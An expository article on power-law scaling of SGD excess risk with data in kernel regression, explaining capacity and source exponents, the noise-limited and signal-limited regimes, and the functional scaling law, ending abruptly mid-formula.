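# How the excess risk of SGD scales with the data budget: the noise-limited and signal-limited regimes

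## What does it mean for excess risk to follow a power law in the data budget?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fits a predictive model to data a few examples at a time. At each step it compares the model's predictions on those examples with the correct answers, then shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Most large machine-learning systems train with SGD or a close relative of it, and researchers have repeatedly found that the error falls as a power law as the amount of data grows. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known version, for language models, in 2020. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates it with the loss as a constant floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as a power of the model's size and the other as a power of the dataset's size.

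The exponents in that formula come from curves fitted to training runs. For regression with a squared loss, theorists can instead calculate the exponent from two properties of the problem. The calculation also shows which of two obstacles keeps the error high.

### The regression problem

In linear regression on features, a fixed feature map φ turns each input x into a list of numbers φ_1(x), φ_2(x) and so on. The model predicts with a weighted sum of them,

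f(x; θ) = θ_1 φ_1(x) + θ_2 φ_2(x) + … ,

and training is the search for good weights θ. The features can be as curved as one likes; only the dependence on the weights is linear. Kernel regression is the same model with a list of features that may be infinite. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2018), in *Statistical Optimality of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Hard Learning Problems*, give a compact example. The inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the features are waves of every whole-number frequency k, each scaled down by a factor of k, and the target is a step that jumps from −1 to 1 at the midpoint. No finite sum of waves reproduces the jump exactly, so however long training lasts, some of the target is still missing.

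SGD can train a model with infinitely many weights without storing the weights themselves. Dieuleveut and Bach (2014), in *Non-parametric Stochastic Approximation with Large Step-sizes*, write the model after n samples as a sum of n functions, one for each input seen. They build these functions from the kernel K(x, x') = φ_1(x)φ_1(x') + φ_2(x)φ_2(x') + …, so each new sample adds one coefficient to the n already in memory. If the kernel is the dot product of two input vectors, the method reduces to ordinary least squares.

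The labels are imperfect. Each label y equals the target value f*(x), itself a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights θ*, plus label noise ε: a random error with mean zero and variance σ² that has no connection with x. The squared loss on one example is ½(f(x; θ) − y)². Its average over all possible examples, the population risk, splits into two parts. Write the gap between prediction and label as (f − f*) − ε, square it and take the average; the cross term vanishes, because ε is independent of x and averages to zero. What remains is

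population risk = ½ E[(f(x; θ) − f*(x))²] + σ²/2.

No predictor can remove the second term, not even f* itself. The first term is the excess risk: the expected loss minus the loss of the best possible predictor. (Dieuleveut and Bach leave out the factor ½, which changes no exponent.)

### Training on each sample once

SGD starts from θ = 0. At step k it draws B fresh examples, where B is the batch size, and makes the update

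θ_(k+1) = θ_k + η_k × [average over the batch of (y − f(x; θ_k)) φ(x)].

If the model's prediction is too low on an example, the update raises the weights of the features that are positive on that example and lowers the others. The learning rate η_k sets the step size, and a learning-rate schedule is a rule for changing η_k during training.

A batch is a small sample, so its average gradient differs from the average over the whole population. This difference is called gradient noise. *Momentum in large-batch training* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates it into two parts. The first comes from the random choice of inputs, and its variance is proportional to the current excess risk, so it fades as the model nears the target. The second comes from label noise and persists even at the target. The variance of both parts falls as 1/B, where B is the batch size.

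In one-pass training, SGD uses each sample only once, so N steps with batch size B require a data budget of D = NB samples. A budget of 16,384 samples allows 16,384 steps with single samples, or 256 steps with batches of 64. Using one pass keeps the mathematics manageable because each new batch is independent of the current weights. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, who study repeated passes, found that the single-pass proofs fail as soon as SGD reuses a sample.

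This restriction is also realistic, as Wang and colleagues note that language-model pretraining often runs in this one-pass regime. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* that the computation needed to train a fixed model then grows in proportion to the number of samples, so the data budget also measures computation.

### Reading the exponent

Excess risk follows a power law in the data budget when it behaves like C × D^(−γ), with a constant C and a positive number γ, the data-scaling exponent. Taking logarithms gives

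log(excess risk) = log C − γ log D,

which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. The slope of the line is −γ, and C only moves the line up or down. A straight line on such a plot means that every tenfold increase in data divides the excess risk by the same factor, 10^γ, whether the increase is from a thousand samples to ten thousand or from a million to ten million.

| Exponent γ | Ten times the data divides excess risk by | A thousand times the data divides it by | Data needed to halve it |
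|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 8 | 10 times as much |
| 0.545 | 3.5 | 43 | 3.6 times as much |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 times as much |

The exponent therefore matters to anyone deciding whether to collect more data. A thousandfold increase in data cuts the excess risk to about an eighth of its original value when γ = 0.3, and to about a forty-third when γ = 0.545. The effect of a small difference in γ grows with each further tenfold increase in data. The value γ = 1 in the last row is the classical rate for regression with a fixed, finite number of features. With infinitely many features, the rate is generally slower.

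The other two values come from a single regression problem in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The theoretical exponent of well-tuned SGD on that problem is 0.3, and the exponent of SignSGD, a variant that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, is 0.545. The data, features and target are the same in both cases, so the exponent depends on the algorithm as well as the data.

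The power law appears as a straight line on a log-log plot only after the floor σ²/2 is subtracted from the total loss. For example, if σ = 1 and γ = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in data that reduces the excess risk from 0.1 to 0.0126 reduces the total loss only from 0.6 to about 0.513. A log-log plot of the total loss therefore bends towards the horizontal, even though the excess risk follows an exact power law.

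Each point on the line is the final error of a separate training run with its own data budget. The learning rate is usually retuned for each budget, as Wang and colleagues did when comparing SGD with SignSGD. The error within a single run can follow a very different curve.

A better exponent guarantees lower excess risk only when D is large enough. For example, an excess risk of 5 × D^(−0.545) is higher than one of D^(−0.3) until D reaches about 700.

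### One direction at a time

The value of γ depends on how the problem decomposes into directions. Features are usually correlated and differ in size, and the covariance matrix H = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] describes both their correlations and their sizes. Its eigenvectors, or eigendirections, define combinations of features that are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λ_j is the mean square of the j-th combination, so it measures how strongly the data vary along that direction. The directions are usually numbered from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

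In the example with the waves, different frequencies are already uncorrelated. Each frequency is a direction of its own, with eigenvalue 1/k², and the tenth frequency has a hundredth of the first one's eigenvalue. In other problems the directions are less obvious, but nothing is lost by using them as coordinates, because, as Li and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, rotating the feature space leaves the behaviour of SGD unchanged. In these coordinates the excess risk is a plain sum:

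excess risk = ½ [λ_1(θ_1 − θ*_1)² + λ_2(θ_2 − θ*_2)² + …].

Each direction contributes its own squared error, weighted by its eigenvalue.

SGD learns strong directions before weak ones. Leaving gradient noise aside, one step with learning rate η multiplies the error θ_j − θ*_j by 1 − ηλ_j. With η = 0.1, a direction with eigenvalue 1 loses a tenth of its error at every step, and a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 loses a thousandth. With infinitely many directions, there are always some that still have nearly all their initial error.

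The error along any single direction shrinks exponentially with training time. Li and colleagues describe each direction as a separate small learning task and find the power law in the total error. If the eigenvalues and the target's share in each direction both fall as powers of the direction's index j, the sum of the exponentials falls as a power of training time.

### Two rates and one boundary

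The capacity exponent q > 1 measures how fast the eigenvalues decay. The source exponent s > 0 measures how the target spreads over the directions, and a small s means that much of the target lies where the eigenvalues are small. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, the excess risk of one-pass SGD scales as D^(−sq/(sq+1)) when s is at least 1 − 1/q, and as D^(−s) when s is smaller. Above this boundary, label noise is the limit because a larger learning rate would let SGD learn more of the target but would also let in too much noise. Below it, a larger learning rate would help if it didn't make SGD diverge, and the part of the target not yet learned dominates the error. The exponent is the smaller of s and sq/(sq+1), which are equal at the boundary, so it is continuous there but its slope changes.

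Dieuleveut and Bach proved both rates for the average of all the models that SGD passes through, the first rate for s up to 2. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved both rates for the final model alone, without the logarithmic factors in earlier results for the final model.

In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang and colleagues tested both rates in simulations. They set q = 2, which puts the boundary between the two regimes at s = 0.5, and ran SGD on one problem on each side, with batch sizes optimised according to their theory. For s = 1, the predicted exponent is 2/3, so a thousandfold increase in data should divide the excess risk by 100. For s = 0.4, the predicted exponent is 0.4, so the same increase should divide it by only about 16. The measured slopes closely matched both predictions.

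Most papers use "easy task" for the case where s is at least 1 − 1/q and "hard task" for the case where it is smaller, though Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues refer to easy and hard problems, and Li and colleagues (2025) to easy-learning and hard-learning regimes. Dieuleveut and Bach write α for q and 2r for s, and several recent papers write β for q. The names "noise-limited" for the easy case and "signal-limited" for the hard one are more descriptive because they identify what sets the rate. They also fit the older analysis by Dieuleveut and Bach, who found that in the hard region the step size stays constant and the error left over from the starting point, which they call "bias", dominates the "variance" that noise causes.

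A task classed as hard can improve faster with data than one classed as easy. With s = 0.3 and q = 1.2, the boundary is about 0.17, so the task counts as easy, and its exponent is about 0.26. With the same s and q = 4, the boundary is 0.75, so the task counts as hard, but its exponent is 0.3. The second task is called hard because one-pass SGD falls short of the best exponent that any method could guarantee for those values of s and q, which is 0.545. On the easy task, SGD attains the best exponent.

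## What do the source and capacity conditions say about a problem?

The exponents q and s are properties of the regression problem and are fixed before training starts. The capacity condition defines q, which depends on the features and the distribution of the inputs. The source condition defines s, which depends on how the target relates to those features. Neither exponent depends on label noise.

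### Two power laws

In their SignSGD paper, Wang and colleagues write the conditions as two power laws:

- capacity condition: λ_j ≈ j^(−q), with q > 1
- source condition: λ_j|θ*_j|² ≈ j^(−(1+sq)), with s > 0

The sign ≈ means equality up to a constant factor. In the first line, for example, there are positive constants c and C, the same for every j, such that λ_j lies between c j^(−q) and C j^(−q). The conditions are two-sided because they give both lower and upper bounds.

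The target's energy in direction j is λ_j|θ*_j|². This is the mean square of the target's component in that direction, θ*_j φ_j(x), because φ_j(x)² has mean λ_j. The directions are uncorrelated, so their energies add up to the mean square of the whole target. At the start of training, when all the weights are zero, each direction contributes half its energy to the excess risk.

The exponent 1 + sq includes the 1 because a sum of terms j^(−p) is finite only if p is above 1. Requiring s > 0 therefore means requiring the target to have a finite mean square. The energy beyond the first J directions is then roughly J^(−sq). If a method learned the first J directions perfectly and nothing else, its excess risk would fall at that rate as J grew. Learning ten times as many directions would divide the excess risk by ten if sq = 1 and by a thousand if sq = 3.

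The exponent s can also be interpreted through the eigenvalues. Since λ_J is about J^(−q), the leftover energy J^(−sq) is about λ_J^s, so the directions with eigenvalues below λ hold a total energy of order λ^s. SGD learns strong directions first, so s measures how quickly the unlearned part of the target shrinks as training reaches weaker directions. Lowering λ by a factor of 10,000 cuts the leftover energy by the same factor if s = 1, but only by a factor of 10 if s = 1/4.

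### Why q must exceed 1, and what a larger q does

The eigenvalues add up to the average of K(x, x), the squared length of the feature vector. If q is 1 or less and there are infinitely many features, this sum is infinite.

An infinite sum is a problem for SGD. An update on one example multiplies the model's error on that example by 1 − ηK(x, x). When K(x, x) exceeds 2/η, the update overshoots so far that the error grows. If K(x, x) is infinite on average, no fixed learning rate keeps the updates stable.

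Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied SGD on power-law features that a random matrix compresses into a smaller number of trainable weights. They found that the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to v^(q−1) when q is below 1 and the number of features, v, is large but finite. At q = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in features requires a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Above q = 1 this dependence disappears because the sum of the eigenvalues stays bounded as v grows. At q = 2, for example, the eigenvalues j^(−2) never add up to more than about 1.64.

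When q is larger, the model can use fewer features in practice. Li et al. (2025) show this by rescaling every feature to unit size, which puts a factor of j^(−q/2) in front of the j-th one. The hundredth feature then needs a weight of about 32 to contribute at full strength if q = 1.5, 100 if q = 2 and 10,000 if q = 4.

The number of usable directions also falls as q grows. If a direction is usable when its eigenvalue is at least a millionth of the largest, an exact power law has 10,000 usable directions at q = 1.5, 1,000 at q = 2 and only 31 at q = 4. In general, about λ^(−1/q) eigenvalues are above a level λ.

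In *Optimal Rates for Regularized Least-Squares Algorithm*, Caponnetto and De Vito use a smoothed version of this count called the effective dimension. It is the sum of λ_j/(λ_j + λ) over all directions, so a direction adds nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is far above λ and nearly 0 if it is far below. Under the capacity condition, the effective dimension also grows as λ^(−1/q) when λ shrinks.

The term "capacity exponent" is somewhat misleading, since a larger exponent means a smaller capacity. The exponent depends on the input distribution as well as the kernel, because the eigenvalues come from an average over the inputs. If the inputs take only 50 distinct values, at most 50 eigenvalues are above zero, whatever the kernel. Caponnetto and De Vito adopted the effective dimension from earlier work on kernel methods because the bounds they wanted to improve did not reflect the input distribution,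 even though the best possible rates depend heavily on it.

### The weaker conditions in kernel theory

Theorems about kernel methods usually assume less than two exact power laws. Dieuleveut and Bach require only an upper bound on the eigenvalues, λ_j ≤ C j^(−q). Their source condition is that a weighted sum of the target's energies be finite:

Σ_j λ_j|θ*_j|² / λ_j^s < ∞.

Dividing by λ_j^s gives the weak directions a large weight, so the sum is finite only if the target has little energy there. The name "source condition" reflects an equivalent definition. A function satisfies the condition exactly when it can be made from some function g of finite mean square, called the source, by multiplying g's component in each direction by λ_j^(s/2). This smooths g by damping its components in the weak directions, and a larger s smooths it more.

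Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues use the same source condition with a slightly stronger capacity condition, that the sum of λ_j^(1/q) be finite.

A problem can satisfy these inequalities with more than one pair of exponents. For example, eigenvalues that fall as j^(−4) satisfy the upper bound with q = 4, q = 3 or q = 2. A pair of exponents here defines a class of problems, and raising either exponent makes the class smaller.

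Dieuleveut and Bach note that even a finite list of d features satisfies the upper bound for every q, with a constant proportional to d^q. With 100 features and q = 4, that factor is 100 million, so the bound is true but too loose to be useful at ordinary sample sizes. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues handle this by assuming that the constants are small compared with the number of samples.

A target that follows the two-sided power law with exponent s satisfies the weaker condition for every exponent below s, but not at s itself, where the weighted sum is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … and is therefore infinite. Dieuleveut and Bach still match the two sets of conditions at the same s, because the gap between the exponents is arbitrarily small.

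Caponnetto and De Vito's version, the standard reference since 2007, covers fewer problems. Their parameters b and c correspond to q and s, and they prove an optimal rate with exponent bc/(bc + 1), which is the noise-limited exponent sq/(sq + 1). But they take c between 1 and 2 and assume that a function in the kernel's function space attains the lowest possible risk. The signal-limited regime has s below 1 − 1/q, and therefore below 1, so their assumptions exclude it.

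The choice between one-sided and two-sided conditions makes no difference to worst-case rates, according to *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026). The hardest problems that the upper bound allows are those whose eigenvalues actually follow j^(−q), and the two-sided condition includes them too.

The lower bound on the eigenvalues does matter for comparing algorithms on individual problems. Wu and colleagues compared SGD with full-batch gradient descent, which uses every sample at every step. If the eigenvalues follow the power law from above and below, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time has an excess risk at most a constant factor larger than SGD's. With only the upper bound, and q between 1 and 1.4, they found problems on which gradient descent's excess risk is larger than SGD's by a power of the sample size. Those problems have one sizeable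 eigenvalue and many tiny, equal ones, so the spectrum stays below the power-law curve but doesn't follow it.

### The target's smoothness and its difficulty for a given kernel

The target's energies fall as j^(−(1+sq)), so they determine the product sq, and dividing it by q gives s. Li and colleagues (2025) call the product the task's intrinsic difficulty and s its difficulty relative to the model. If a new kernel has the same eigendirections in the same order, the target's energies don't change, so sq stays fixed and s rises when q falls. The same target is then easier relative to the new kernel, which has more usable features.

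The condition about eigendirections is essential. A kernel with different directions spreads the target's energy differently, and sq can change too.

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give a standard family of problems in which the product sq depends only on the target's smoothness and the number of input coordinates, not on the kernel. The inputs have d coordinates, the target has p derivatives, and the kernel's function space consists of functions with m derivatives, where m is above d/2. Then q = 2m/d and s = p/m, so m cancels and sq = 2p/d. A target with two derivatives has sq = 4 if the input has one coordinate, but 0.4 if it has ten.

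### An example on the circle

The simplest case in which different kernels share their eigendirections is a circle. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with the two ends joined, and the kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. The eigendirections are then sine and cosine waves of whole-number frequency k, and choosing a different kernel of this type changes only the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are k^(−4), the capacity exponent is q = 4. Each frequency has one sine and one cosine, so the eigenvalues come in pairs, but numbering the directions by frequency changes only constants.

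The first target is the step function from the earlier example with waves. The amplitude of its wave at frequency k is proportional to 1/k, so its energy falls as k^(−2). Setting 1 + sq = 2 gives sq = 1, and with q = 4 this means s = 1/4. (The even frequencies are missing from this step. The power law holds on the odd ones, and the gaps again affect only constants.)

Integrating a wave of frequency k divides its amplitude by 2πk. Each integration of the target therefore divides its energy at frequency k by (2πk)², which adds 2 to sq. Integrating the step, which averages zero, gives a triangle wave, a continuous function with corners, with sq = 3 and s = 3/4. Integrating again gives a function whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps, with sq = 5 and s = 5/4.

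For the same step function, changing the kernel changes q and s but leaves their product at 1. The earlier example's eigenvalues of k^(−2) give q = 2 and s = 1/2, while eigenvalues of k^(−1.5) give q = 1.5 and s = 2/3.

Dieuleveut and Bach used this construction in their simulations. One of their targets is a parabola that repeats around the circle, with a corner where its ends meet. Like the triangle wave, it has sq = 3. They trained on it with two kernels, one with q = 2 (so s = 3/2) and one with q = 4 (so s = 3/4). The predicted data-scaling exponent is 0.75 in both cases, and they measured 0.70 and 0.71.

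### What the boundary means for the target's coefficients

The boundary between the two regimes, s = 1 − 1/q, looks arbitrary as a formula. Multiplying the inequality s ≥ 1 − 1/q by q and rearranging gives

1 + sq ≥ q.

The left side is the decay exponent of the target's energies, and the right side is the decay exponent of the eigenvalues. A problem is therefore in the noise-limited regime when the target's energies decay at least as fast as the eigenvalues.

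Dividing the energy by the eigenvalue gives the squared coefficient:

|θ*_j|² ≈ j^(q−1−sq).

If 1 + sq ≥ q, the exponent is zero or negative and the coefficients θ*_j stay bounded. Otherwise they grow without limit, so SGD has to find larger weights in the directions where it learns most slowly. For the step function with q = 4, the correct weight at frequency 101 is 101 times as large as at frequency 1, while the eigenvalue is about a hundred million times smaller.

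Requiring bounded coefficients is weaker than requiring the function to belong to the kernel's function space. A function belongs to that space if its norm is finite, which means that the squares |θ*_j|² have a finite sum. The sum is finite only if the exponent q − 1 − sq is below −1, which requires s > 1.

On the circle with q = 4, this space consists of functions whose second derivative has a finite mean square. The triangle wave is not in the space because its slope jumps. The smoother function is in the space because its second derivative jumps but stays finite.

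| Target | q | sq | s | Boundary 1 − 1/q | Coefficients θ*_k | In the function space? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | grow as k | no |
| Step | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | stay level | no |
| Step | 1.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | shrink as k^(−1/4) | no |
| Triangle wave | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | stay level | no |
| Second derivative jumps | 4 | 5 | 5/4 | 3/4 | shrink as 1/k | yes |

Two of the rows lie exactly on the boundary. One of them, the step function with q = 2, is the example that Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues present as a typical hard problem. Their definitions of easy and hard both include the boundary, so the problem fits their definition of hard, but it is noise-limited under the convention s ≥ 1 − 1/q.

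When s is between 1 − 1/q and 1, the target lies outside the function space but its coefficients stay bounded. Dieuleveut and Bach's optimal rate also holds in this range. The fitted functions approach the target in mean square, even though their norms grow to infinity. For the step function on the circle, s can fall within this range but not above it, since s > 1 would require q < 1.

The inequality 1 + sq ≥ q also limits the choice of kernel. A target with a given sq is in the noise-limited regime if q is at most 1 + sq, which is 2 for the step, 4 for the triangle wave and 6 for the smoother function. Dieuleveut and Bach add a lower limit of q > sq/2, because their averaged version of SGD stops benefiting from extra smoothness at s = 2. For the triangle wave, the two limits restrict q to values above 1.5 and up to 4.

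For kernels with m derivatives, the upper limit becomes m ≤ p + d/2. The kernel's functions can have at most d/2 more derivatives than the target, where d is the number of input coordinates.

### Translating the notation

Papers on this subject use the same letters for different quantities, so the table gives q, s, the energy exponent 1 + sq and the boundary in each paper's notation.

| Work | q | s | 1 + sq | Boundary |
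|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SignSGD paper; Li and colleagues, 2026 | q | s | 1 + sq | s = 1 − 1/q |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | β | s | 1 + sβ | s = 1 − 1/β |
| Dieuleveut and Bach; Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues | α | 2r | 1 + 2αr | r = (α − 1)/(2α) |
| Wu and colleagues | a | 2r | 1 + 2ar | r = (a − 1)/(2a) |
| Caponnetto and De Vito | b | c | 1 + bc | outside their class |
| Paquette and colleagues | 2α | (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α) | 2α + 2β | β = 0 |

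The last row applies to the features before the random matrix compresses them. Paquette and colleagues specify the target's coefficients directly, as j^(−β), so the boundary at β = 0 separates coefficients that grow with j from those that decay. The target has a finite norm when β is above 1/2.

The letter α is the most confusing. It means q in Dieuleveut and Bach, half of q in Paquette and colleagues, the product sq in Li and colleagues (2025), and s + 1/q in the SignSGD paper. The letter s also has other meanings. It is a constant factor in Dieuleveut and Bach's eigenvalue bound, and the number of derivatives of the target in one example by Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues.

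## How does SGD turn the spectrum into two competing errors?

The excess risk of one-pass SGD comes from the part of the target that SGD has not yet learned and the error that noisy gradients have left in the weights. The calculation treats each direction separately, then adds up their contributions. It starts with the unlearned part of the target, assuming there is no noise.

### What remains of the target

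Let u_j = θ_j − θ*_j be the error in direction j. It starts at −θ*_j, because every weight starts at zero. The factor 1 − ηλ_j by which each noiseless step multiplies this error is close to exp(−ηλ_j) when ηλ_j is small: 0.900 against 0.905 for ηλ_j = 0.1. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so after k steps

u_j ≈ −θ*_j exp(−λ_j t), with t = η_0 + η_1 + … + η_(k−1).

Li and colleagues (2025) call t the intrinsic time. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and ten thousand steps at 0.01 both give t = 100 and leave the same part of the target unlearned. T is the intrinsic time at the end of training.

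Direction j is mostly learned once λ_j t exceeds 1. Since λ_j is about j^(−q), this happens for j below t^(1/q), so SGD has learned about t^(1/q) directions by intrinsic time t. For example, 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 give t = 10^4, and with q = 4, SGD has then learned about 10 directions.

| Direction j | Eigenvalue j^(−4) | λ_j t | Share of the initial error left | Share of the initial risk left |
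|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0016 | 16 | 0.00001% | practically none |
| 8 | 0.00024 | 2.4 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 12 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 20 | 0.000006 | 0.06 | 94% | 88% |

SGD has finished learning direction 5 but has barely started learning direction 20. Learning 20 directions takes 16 times as much intrinsic time as learning 10.

The risk column is the square of the error column, because the loss is quadratic. Adding up what is left in every direction, and leaving out the factor ½, gives the signal term:

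S(t) = Σ_j λ_j|θ*_j|² exp(−2λ_j t).

Directions below t^(1/q) contribute almost nothing to this sum, and directions well above it contribute nearly all their energy. Under the source condition, the energy beyond the first J directions is about J^(−sq). Setting J = t^(1/q) gives

S(t) ≈ t^(−s).

For a fixed s, the signal term does not depend on the capacity exponent q, because two effects cancel. A larger q means fewer learned directions at a given t, but it also makes the target's energy fall faster from one direction to the next. For the step function on the circle with q = 4, where s = 1/4, the signal term at t = 10^4 is about 0.1.

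Treating each direction as either learned or unlearned is a crude approximation, but it gives the right exponent. Li and colleagues replace the sum with an integral over eigenvalues, ∫ u^(s−1) exp(−2ut) du, which also falls as t^(−s).

### Additive and multiplicative noise

The formula for the gradient on a single example separates the two parts of gradient noise, one from the choice of inputs and one from the labels. This gradient is φφᵀu − εφ, where φ stands for the feature vector φ(x), u for the vector of errors and ε for the label noise. The average over all examples is Hu. Subtracting it leaves the gradient noise,

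(φφᵀ − H)u − εφ.

*Accelerated SGD for Non-Strongly-Convex Least Squares* (2022) calls the first part multiplicative noise and the second part additive noise. The multiplicative part is a random matrix times the current error u, so it vanishes at the optimum, where u = 0, while the additive part remains.

This difference determines whether SGD can reach the optimum without lowering its learning rate. *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions* (2022) reports that, on quadratic problems, the loss converges to zero under multiplicative noise but to a positive value under additive noise. The speed of convergence also depends on the strength of the multiplicative noise, but not on that of the additive noise.

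Many analyses keep only the additive noise. In *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression* (2016), this simplification corresponds to a learner that knows the distribution of the inputs, and can therefore compute H, but doesn't know how the labels behave. Ordinary SGD also has multiplicative noise, which makes it harder to analyse.

For the excess risk, it matters how the noise spreads over the directions. The additive part in direction j is εφ_j(x), which has variance σ²λ_j. Li and colleagues prove that the multiplicative part is also proportional to λ_j under mild conditions on the features. If the features are Gaussian and the current excess risk is E, the total variance in direction j on a single example lies between

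λ_j(σ² + 2E) and λ_j(σ² + 4E).

The eigenvalue λ_j is also the curvature (second derivative) of the risk in direction j. Gradient noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the risk curves most, which are also the directions that SGD corrects fastest. Once E has fallen below σ², the additive part makes up at least a constant fraction of the noise, so the total variance in direction j is σ²λ_j up to a constant factor.

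### The forgetting kernel

A noisy step with learning rate η displaces the weights by η times the gradient noise. It adds about η²σ²λ_j to the mean squared error in direction j. Later steps shrink this new error just as they shrink the initial one, so after a further intrinsic time τ only the fraction exp(−2λ_j τ) remains. The excess risk then weights each squared error by λ_j once more. An injection of unit size, with η²σ² = 1, therefore leaves a residual risk of

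K(τ) = Σ_j λ_j² exp(−2λ_j τ).

Li and colleagues call K the forgetting kernel. Its exponent follows from the same argument as before. By the time τ has passed, SGD has removed the noise from directions below J = τ^(1/q). The rest is the sum of j^(−2q) beyond J, which is about J^(1−2q), so

K(τ) ≈ τ^(−(2−1/q)).

At q = 4 the exponent is 1.75, so waiting ten times as long divides the residual risk by 56. At q = 1.5 the exponent is 4/3, and the same wait divides it by only 22. Noise therefore lasts longer when the kernel has many usable features.

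An injection of noise affects the risk like an extra target with energies j^(−2q). Setting this equal to j^(−(1+sq)) gives a source exponent of s = 2 − 1/q, which is always above 1. Noise is therefore easier to remove than most of the targets considered so far.

The total effect of noise at a constant learning rate stays bounded because the noise is aligned with curvature. This alignment contributes an extra factor of λ_j to the sum, which raises the kernel's decay exponent above 1. If every direction received the same amount of noise, that factor would drop out and the kernel would fall only as τ^(−(1−1/q)). The total would then keep growing throughout training, because the exponent 1−1/q is below 1.

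### The functional scaling law

The expected excess risk is the signal term plus what remains of every past injection. For batch size B, this gives the functional scaling law:

E_k ≈ S(t_k) + (σ²/B) × Σ_(i=0)^(k−1) K(t_k − t_i) η_i².

Here E_k is the expected excess risk after k steps, and t_k is the intrinsic time at step k. The sum runs over all earlier steps i. The size of the injection at step i is η_i²σ²/B, where the 1/B comes from averaging over a batch of B examples. The intrinsic time since step i is t_k − t_i, and K converts it into the residual risk. Li and colleagues write the two functions as (1 + t)^(−s) and (1 + τ)^(−(2−1/q)) so that both stay finite at zero.

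"Functional" means that the formula's input is the whole learning-rate schedule. Raising η_i, the learning rate at step i, has three effects. It increases t_k, which lowers the signal term. It increases the noise injected at step i. It also lengthens the intrinsic time since every earlier step, so the noise from those steps fades further.

If a model keeps only the M strongest features, its excess risk has one more term, of order M^(−sq), for the energy of the features it lacks. The rates in D alone assume that M is large enough to make this term negligible.

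The formula above includes only label noise. The complete version replaces σ² by S(t_i) + σ², and its derivation has to deal with a circularity. The multiplicative noise at each step depends on the current excess risk, which is the quantity that the formula is meant to predict. The direction-by-direction calculation therefore yields an equation with the excess risk on both sides:

E(t) ≈ S(t) + ∫_0^t K(t − z) γ(z) [E(z) + σ²] dz,

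where γ = η/B. (The square of the learning rate has become a single factor because a step with rate η covers an intrinsic time of η.) This is a Volterra equation, a type in which the present value depends on an integral over past values. Earlier work had derived it for general spectra.

Li and colleagues solve the equation by repeatedly substituting its right-hand side into itself. The first substitution adds a term for the noise that earlier noise caused, the second adds a term for the noise caused by that, and so on. If one injection is followed by a secondary one over a total intrinsic time of t, at least one of the two waits lasts t/2 or longer. Because K is a power law, K(t/2) is at most a constant multiple of K(t), and because its exponent is above 1, the integral over the other wait is finite. Each new term is therefore at most a fixed multiple of γ times the previous one. If γ is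 small enough, the terms shrink geometrically, and their sum changes the result only by a constant factor.

The conflict between the two errors arises from label noise. With perfect labels (σ = 0), the only noise left is multiplicative, and its size at intrinsic time z is proportional to S(z). For s below 2 − 1/q, evaluating the integral shows that this noise contributes at most a constant times t^(−s). Sampling noise then never determines the exponent, so the learning rate does not need to be lowered to get a better convergence rate.

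### The noise term as a count of parameters

The size of the noise term depends on the schedule, but a rough calculation gives its value for a schedule with good decay. Take batch size 1, so that D steps use D samples and the average learning rate is T/D. Over the whole run, the squared learning rates add up to about D × (T/D)² = T²/D. If the rate falls suitably towards the end, most of the noise entered long before training stopped, with an intrinsic time of order T still to go. The kernel then multiplies it by T^(−(2−1/q)), which leaves

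noise term ≈ σ² T^(1/q)/D.

Larger batches give the same result. With N steps of batch size B, the squared learning rates add up to T²/N, and the extra factor 1/B makes this T²/D, where D = NB.

In the example with q = 4, T = 10^4 and D = 100,000, the squared rates add up to about 1,000 and the kernel is about 10^(−7), so with σ = 1 the noise term is about 10^(−4). Without any decay, the noise term would be about as large as the learning rate, 0.1, because the most recent injections would still be almost intact.

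In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, Li and colleagues prove that, for given T and D, no schedule can reduce the noise term below T^(1/q)/D, up to a constant. Let φ(τ) be the learning rate at intrinsic time τ. The noise term is the integral of K(T − τ)φ(τ), and the number of steps is the integral of 1/φ(τ), because a lower learning rate needs more steps to cover the same intrinsic time. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two integrals is at least the square of the integral of √K, which is about T^(1/q). Dividing by the number of steps gives the bound.

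The formula can be understood by comparison with least squares, which has an excess risk of about σ²d/D with d parameters and D samples because each parameter picks up a little error from the label noise. SGD at intrinsic time T has learned roughly T^(1/q) directions, and label noise adds about as much error as if it had fitted that many parameters. The infinitely many other directions add very little noise error because SGD has hardly moved along them.

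Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, give a variance formula that makes this count explicit. In the notation used here, it is σ²/D times

(number of directions with λ_j ≥ 1/T) + T² × (sum of λ_j² over the remaining directions),

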